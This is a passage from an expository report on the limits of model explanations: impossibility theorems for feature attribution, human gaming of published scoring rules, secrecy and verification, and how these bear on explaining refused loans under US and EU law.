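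### Ranking two inputs that carry the same information

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that three properties of an importance ranking can be incompatible when inputs are correlated:

- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions give the first a larger score.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
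- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

Suppose the hospital adds the input "inhaler prescribed" to its pneumonia data. Of 1,000 patients, 79 have both asthma and an inhaler, one has only asthma and one has only an inhaler. The hospital refits the formula with the lasso, which tends to keep one of two near-duplicates and set the other's weight to zero. Refits on two slightly different samples could give these results, where importance is the average size of an input's contribution over all 1,000 patients:

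| | Asthma weight | Inhaler weight | Asthma importance | Inhaler importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit A | −0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Refit B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The other weights stay the same. Both refits give the same risk to 998 of the 1,000 patients, but they rank asthma and the inhaler in opposite orders.

The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs first. If it puts asthma first, a stable ranking has to keep that order for refit B. But refit B relies only on the inhaler, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting the inhaler first leads to the same contradiction with refit A. The argument works for any attribution method, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof-checking software Lean.

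Its only assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that training can produce two models like these. Correlation makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. In the paper's simulations, two inputs with a correlation of 0.7 and equal effects on the outcome swapped places in 53% of comparisons between retrained models. When the effects differed by 0.2 (for example, 1.1 and 0.9), the inputs never swapped. At a correlation of 0.9, the same difference of 0.2 gave a swap rate of 48% in one experiment and zero in another. The paper's opening claim that the impossibility holds whenever inputs are correlated is therefore too broad. Still, some instability of this kind appeared in 68% of the 77 public data sets surveyed.

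### What the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) measures

The paper also contains the formula 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between two inputs, which describes how unevenly a single model divides the credit between them. A reader could easily mistake this for a rate of instability. The formula applies to gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

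If the first tree splits the patients by one input, that input uses up most of the information it shares with its near-duplicate. The second input then has only its own share left, 1 − ρ². For T trees, Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of splits as

first input: T / (2 − ρ²)

second input: (1 − ρ²) × T / (2 − ρ²)

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the first input gets about 84 splits and the second about 16. The ratio is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the first input looks about five times as important as its near-duplicate. In real gradient-boosting models, the measured ratio at this correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The formula assumes that each split captures all of the input's information, which a yes-or-no split cannot do.

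The chance of a swap is a separate quantity. If two inputs are exactly interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank first, so two retrained models will order them differently about half the time, whatever the correlation. The impossibility proof does not use the formula.

### Averaging, and what it gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. In the example, asthma and the inhaler then tie at 0.02. The tie is stable, but the ranking no longer orders every pair of inputs. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated inputs swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. Harder cases need more models. In a breast cancer data set, one pair of tumour measurements still swapped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped swapping only with 50.

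The tie also fails the literal definition of faithfulness, because refit A gives asthma the larger score but the ranking does not put asthma first. Caraker and colleagues do not count this as an error, since a tie does not specify an order. Under the literal definition, faithfulness and stability would conflict even if we did not require completeness.

A researcher who wants to know which patient records predict survival should probably accept the tie between the two inputs, because the data cannot separate them. An auditor of the hospital's software should instead give up stability and examine the refit the hospital uses, because averaged attributions would hide how the refits differ. For a 60-year-old with low blood pressure and an inhaler but no asthma, refit A gives a risk of 14.2% and refit B 9.1%, so only refit A flags the patient.

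The hospital could also remove the assumption by deleting one of the columns or making the software always prefer asthma. As with the constrained asthma weight, the resulting stability would not be evidence about asthma.

### Attributions that add up but hide the direction

Retraining is not the only source of trouble. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that common attributions for one fixed model can fail to reveal what a small change to an input would do. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, and "complete" has a different meaning here:

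- Attributions are complete if they add up as Shapley values do, to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of baseline cases.
- A method is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate functions of each input, each input receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. In an invented example, two models differ only in how they treat age, and the baseline patient is 50. In the first model, age adds 0.04 to the log-odds per year. In the second, it adds 0.08 per year up to age 65 and then subtracts 0.08 per year. By age 70, age has added 0.8 relative to the baseline in both models, so any complete and linear method gives it an attribution of +0.8 in each. But one more year raises the predicted risk in the first model and lowers it in the second.

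The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether a model's output rises or falls near a patient. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the patient's, and that the model's output can vary freely there, as a neural network's can. Changing the output there can then give the attribution any chosen value, whatever the model does near the patient.

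This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a family of simple curves with a random parameter, the sign of the attribution contradicted the true direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight real data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding the direction of an input's effect and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

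People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's result.

The easiest premise to drop is that a doctor must use the attribution to find the effect of one more year of age. The doctor can enter 71 and run the model again. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes, and the attributions give the right direction for a linear formula such as the original pneumonia model.

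### Advice that cannot change smoothly

People affected by a decision often want recourse, meaning a change they could make to get a different result. They might also expect similar people to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no single method of giving advice can satisfy both demands.

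One of their examples comes from an author's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In their simplified version, software accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the background and the person is large enough. Let d be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software accepts pictures with d at least 10 or at most −10, and that the applicant can change d by up to 12.

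1. If d is −3, the applicant can only succeed by darkening the background, so the advice has to be negative.
2. If d is 3, only lightening it works, so the advice has to be positive.
3. If d is between −2 and 2, either change works, and the advice may point in either direction but may not be zero.
4. Advice that changes smoothly from negative to positive has to pass through zero somewhere between −2 and 2, where zero is not allowed.

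Under the general theorem, such a model exists for any reasonable goal, given mild conditions such as enough room among the possible inputs to build an example of this kind. Other models may still allow good advice. If the accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted cases is also accepted, advice to move to the nearest accepted case is both useful and smooth. Linear formulas meet this condition when people can change the inputs freely.

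Fokkema and colleagues would give up smoothness before recourse, because useless advice defeats the purpose. But they prefer to drop the demand for a single answer. The software could tell each applicant all the changes that would work for them, so an applicant near the middle would learn that either a darker or a lighter background is enough.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a simpler conflict, which the hospital's 10% threshold illustrated earlier. If an explanation must change by at least a fixed fraction of any change in the output, it must jump wherever the output jumps. The hospital can avoid this by explaining the risk instead of the flag, because the risk changes gradually with age.

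### Short explanations of complicated behaviour

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations of a model's entire behaviour. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as anyone likes. They prove that, apart from small terms,

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

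The complexity is the average length, over cases, of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. The prediction error is the information still needed to identify the right output after the model makes its prediction. Both are measured in bits.

The reasoning resembles file compression. A complete explanation of the model, together with corrections for its errors, is enough to reconstruct the right output, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest possible description of that output. For example, if a typical output takes at least 1,000,000 bits to describe and correcting a good model's errors takes 200,000, the explanation needs at least about 800,000 bits. At eight bits per character, that is roughly 17,000 words.

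Length is only a rough measure of readability, but people can't absorb an explanation of unlimited length. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should expect explanations of capable systems to be incomplete. An incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, a proved sufficient reason why a model flagged one patient is short and exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

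### Publishing a rule that people can game

Nobody has proved that openness must make a model less accurate, but people change their behaviour when they know the model's rule. A 60-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma could get the pneumonia model to flag them by not mentioning the asthma. Doctors would then treat the patient without knowing about the asthma.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) documents a large case in Colombia. From 1994, municipalities interviewed households and calculated a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47. Camacho and Conover also identified municipalities where unusually many families had almost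 identical answers. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and interviewers had visited 91% of them after 1997.

The timing alone does not prove that the formula's release caused the break, but a change in actual poverty is an unlikely explanation, because household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed a smooth distribution. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Keeping the formula secret only from applicants would not have prevented this.

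Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested in Kenya how disclosing a model's decision rule affects its predictions. They recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, and offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified a participant as, for example, a high earner. They varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosure made standard models predict about 23% less well.

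They also built models designed to account for gaming. They first paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake, and then trained the models to allow for this difficulty. With these models, disclosure reduced performance by only about 8%. The researchers were still revising the work in August 2026, under the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, so the final figures may differ.

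Their solution can make a rule harder to understand. Complex measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies, were harder to fake than simple ones, such as the average length. A rule that resists gaming may therefore use inputs that mean less to the people it is applied to. Inputs that cause the outcome are a better choice where they exist, because people who change them also change the outcome. For example, a student who studies to pass an exam also learns something.

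### Keeping the model secret

A company may also worry that competitors will copy its model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) show in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that a company can give faithful explanations while revealing little about its model. Their method applies to models made of if-then rules. If the bank's rule is "refuse if income is below 5,000", an applicant aged 20 might receive the explanation "income below 5,000 and age 20 or less". This explanation is true because the bank refuses everyone who meets both conditions, but it does not reveal that the bank also refuses older people with incomes below 5,000. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the data as possible.

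Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit data sets, with a simulated attacker who could submit 2,000 applications and train a copy of the model on the answers. On two of the data sets, the method usually made the copies less accurate than revealing the matching rule did, and the effect was weaker on the third. Its explanations never covered an applicant whom the model would accept, whereas LIME's had false positive rates of 3% to 20%. No method can stop an attacker who submits enough applications, even if the bank gives no explanations.

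The protection can mislead the applicant. A 20-year-old could reasonably but wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help. In the terms used earlier for proofs, the explanation is a sufficient reason but not a minimal one. Faithfulness and secrecy are compatible here only because the definition of faithfulness allows irrelevant conditions.

Some kinds of verification are also possible when the model is secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The bank first publishes a commitment, which hides the model's weights but prevents the bank from changing them later. For each application, the bank then sends a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. The bank and the customer both contribute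 to the random number used to generate LIME's altered copies, so the bank cannot pick copies that make it look good.

For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof shows that the bank ran LIME honestly, but LIME can describe the model inaccurately, so a customer could receive a misleading explanation along with a valid proof.

### Which pairs conflict

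The verdicts below apply only under the conditions in the last column. Several rows split a criterion into parts because the proofs concern narrower properties than the criteria.

| Pair | Verdict | Conditions or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and stability across retraining | Proved incompatible | Caraker and colleagues: rankings without ties, if retraining can reverse the order of two inputs |
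| Faithfulness and stability across inputs | Proved incompatible | *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*: wherever the model's output jumps |
| Recourse and stability across inputs | Proved incompatible | Fokkema and colleagues: some models, if each person gets a single piece of advice |
| Attributions that add up and knowledge of small changes | Proved incompatible | Bilodeau and colleagues: flexible models, if the user has only a complete and linear attribution |
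| Short explanations and complete faithfulness | Proved incompatible | Suzuki and Wang: accurate models of complex tasks |
| Openness and resistance to gaming | Observed to conflict | Poverty scores in Colombia and phone data in Kenya |
| Transparency and accuracy | Observed to conflict in some cases | Language models with a readable stage; often little or no conflict on tabular data |
| Persuasiveness and faithfulness | Observed to conflict in some cases | Explanations trained to match human wording or markings |
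| Agreement with domain knowledge and accuracy | Observed to conflict in some cases | River models with biased rainfall records |
| Secrecy and faithfulness | Compatible | Zhong and colleagues: rule-based models, if explanations may include irrelevant conditions |
| Secrecy and verifiability | Compatible | Yadav and colleagues: proof of the calculation, not of the explanation method |
| Transparency and retraceability | Compatible | The pneumonia formula with complete records |
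| Transparency and causal understanding of the world | Compatible | A readable model, if separate evidence supports the causal assumptions |

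## Explaining a refused loan: the criteria in practice

For decades, lenders have had to explain individual decisions, so a refused loan is a good case for applying all five criteria together. A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, and the lender must choose which to include.

### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or disclose the applicant's right to ask for them. The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. The reasons were also supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their next application.

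Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons. A lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the rule. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains these requirements:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
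- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

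Lenders must therefore put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The interpretation leaves them some choice in how to select the reasons. For example, they may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using the average either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there may be no separate scores to compare.

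### Does the guidance on complex models still stand?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A 2023 circular covers the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It said it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It also criticized some of its past guidance for going beyond the law, but did not say this of either circular.

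The duty to give reasons has not changed, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A CFPB rule from April 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned neutral policies with discriminatory results, but left the notice requirements in place. A lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants accurate reasons, although the regulator now offers less guidance on how to do so and is less willing to enforce the duty.

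### Two European rights

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

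According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

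Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The July 2026 amendment that delayed the Act's logging duty also postponed its other rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement may not cover Article 86 itself, but the right it grants depends on the high-risk classification, so refused applicants will probably be able to use it only from that date. Until then, they have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

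### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the American bank Wells Fargo propose a way to choose the reasons for a refusal. They compare the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would accept, and divide the difference between the two in log-odds of default among the inputs, using a version of Shapley values called Baseline Shapley. The bank later filed a patent application for the method.

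For a model f with two inputs, let D stand for the refused applicant's values and A for the accepted reference's. Then

contribution of input 1 = ½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

This is the average effect of switching input 1 from the reference's value to the applicant's, taken over two cases, one with input 2 at the applicant's value and one with it at the reference's. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched, as other Shapley methods do. Ten inputs require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the model, which take a computer very little time.

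Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit customers. A neural network estimated the probability of default from ten inputs, and an imaginary lender refused anyone above 25%. One applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The reference profile, which took the 75th percentile of each input, had a probability of 1.6%. The difference in log-odds was −0.876 − (−4.117) = 3.241, divided as follows:

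| Input | Contribution | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age (time since the applicant's first credit product) | 1.928 | 59.5% |
| Credit inquiries in the last 12 months | 1.010 | 31.2% |
| Credit card inquiries in the last 24 months | 0.186 | 5.7% |
| Average card balance | 0.112 | 3.5% |
| The other six inputs together | 0.005 | 0.2% |

An inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit record, usually because that person has applied for credit. The two inquiry counts are strongly correlated, so Nair and colleagues also ran the calculation by switching related inputs together as one factor. Credit age then accounted for 59.4% of the difference and inquiries for 36.2%. The applicant's letter would give these two reasons.

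### The test implicit in the procedure

In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues worked out what this procedure assumes about a good explanation. They showed that choosing a fixed number of factors with the largest contributions is equivalent to choosing the letter that does best on the following test:

1. Pick a random group of factors and replace the applicant's values with the reference's.
2. Record how far the log-odds of default fall.
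3. Record what share of the letter's reasons the group included.
4. Repeat this for many groups, and calculate the correlation between the two records.

The test picks very small and very large groups more often than medium-sized ones, in proportions that match the Shapley calculation. Writing the procedure this way shows that someone has to justify the choice of reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together.

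Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons for choosing a reference close to the standard for approval. The letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, the regulator's first example uses people at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants want to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the reference in the worked example has a 1.6% risk, well below the 25% limit.

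How to treat interactions between factors remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds when they occur together, but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

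Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, like the earlier "or" alarm, and an applicant has both, fixing only one would not remove the penalty. Neither problem would then appear in the letter. The law requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to count a joint effect.

Even the choice of reference is less settled than this analysis suggests. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compared two kinds of reference in simulated credit records. Each was a group of 50 people just on the passing side of the limit, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the applicant. Switching between the two changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, whereas replacing the fitted model with the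 simulation's true risk formula changed it for about 7%.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit:

| | Random sample | Most similar people |
|---|---|---|
| People in the reference group with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of available credit in the reference group | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
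| Contribution of credit cards and similar borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |

Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. But the applicant's record and the model are the same across the columns, and both reference groups are close to the approval standard. The random sample seems closer to the regulator's first example, which uses the average for everyone near the passing score. A lender that could choose the reference group after seeing the results could often choose the leading reason too.

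### One refusal, five demands

The applicant with the 29.4% risk shows what each criterion would require of the lender.

**Transparency** would require a scoring formula that people can read. If the lender used an additive formula like the pneumonia model, each contribution would be a weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value, so the lender wouldn't need a Shapley calculation. With the neural network, an employee can understand the table of contributions but not how the score is calculated. A readable formula would help the lender's staff more than the applicant, who would still need a short explanation in plain words.

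**Retraceability** would require the lender to keep records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that Regulation B separately requires record-keeping. To reproduce the reasons as well as the score, the lender would need the applicant's data as they stood on the day, the model version, the 25% limit, the reference profile and the grouping of inputs. If the reference were a random sample of 50 people, the lender would also have to record which people were in it.

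**Verifiability** would require reasons that an auditor can test. Like "asthma mattered", the reason "credit age" alone gives an auditor little to test, so the auditor would have to examine the calculation behind it. Checking that the contributions add up to 3.241 would catch a programming error, but they would add up to the total difference whichever reference profile was used. A better check would fix the definition of a principal reason in advance, rerun the model with the named factors changed, and test whether other reasonable reference profiles give the same letter.

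**Plausibility** would require reasons that make sense for credit. Nair and colleagues constrained their model so that predicted risk could move only in the expected direction for six of the ten inputs. For example, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on their simulated data, where the constrained network had a test AUC of 0.797 and an unconstrained one had 0.787.

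Without such a constraint, an accurate reason can mislead, as the applicant with the overdue account shows. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file added 0.40 to the log-odds relative to the random sample, the second-largest contribution. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built their simulation so that newer files meant lower risk for people who used much of their credit. A letter could accurately give "length of credit history" as a reason, but the applicant would almost certainly think the history was too short.

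**Causal understanding** would require reasons that, if changed, would alter the decision. For the applicant with the 29.4% risk to get below the 25% limit, the log-odds must fall by about 0.22, to −1.099 or lower. The three inquiries in the last year contribute 1.010, or roughly 0.34 each, since the model responds to them almost linearly. Once one of them is more than 12 months old, the predicted risk should fall to about 23%, and the lender would approve the loan. Reducing only the card balance to the reference level would leave the risk at about 27%. These figures describe the model's response and do not establish that avoiding inquiries makes anyone more likely to repay.

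### Where the demands pull apart

Credit age contributed most to this refusal, and the applicant can change it only by waiting. A letter that mentioned only inquiries would be more useful, but it would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. The lender can avoid this conflict by listing the reasons for the refusal and then, under a separate heading, changes that would lead to approval. American law does not require the second list, but the list would serve the law's educational purpose and resembles the explanation the Court of Justice suggested. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some models, if each person gets only one piece of advice, the advice cannot both work and vary smoothly between similar people, so the second list may need to offer alternatives.

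Correlated inputs create a different problem because they compete for space. Another refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example had a default risk of 85.8%. Calculated separately, the largest contributions were the number of accounts recently overdue (31.3%), the total amount overdue (28.9%) and credit age (26.5%). A letter with two reasons would mention late payments twice and leave out credit age. With the late-payment inputs grouped together, they account for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, so both appear. (The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.)

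Grouping makes the letter more informative and less sensitive to how the model divides influence between near-duplicates, but it also makes the reasons less specific. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and the percentage in use as one factor, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one alone would create an impossible record. The group's total doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, so someone at the lender has to decide which to name. The Shapley calculation provides no rule for that decision.

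### Who needs which criterion

Applicants mostly need causal understanding of the model, to know what would change the decision. They also need to see the data behind each reason, because a wrong entry is the easiest problem to fix. Few would benefit from the model's formula or a full record of its training.

The lender needs retraceability to answer a complaint months later, when it may have replaced the model. To satisfy Regulation B, its reasons must also describe the score accurately, even if persuasive but inaccurate ones might reduce complaints.

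An auditor depends on the lender's records but should test the lender's explanations before accepting them. Verifiability therefore matters most to the auditor, including whether an explanation remains stable when the reference profile changes or the model is retrained. A readable model makes this work easier, but an auditor who can run an opaque model can still test many of the reasons given for its decisions.

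Developers have the most use for transparency and plausibility, because they can still change the model. If a long credit history counts against someone, a developer can look for a data error, test whether the pattern is real, and decide whether to constrain it before the lender sends any letters.
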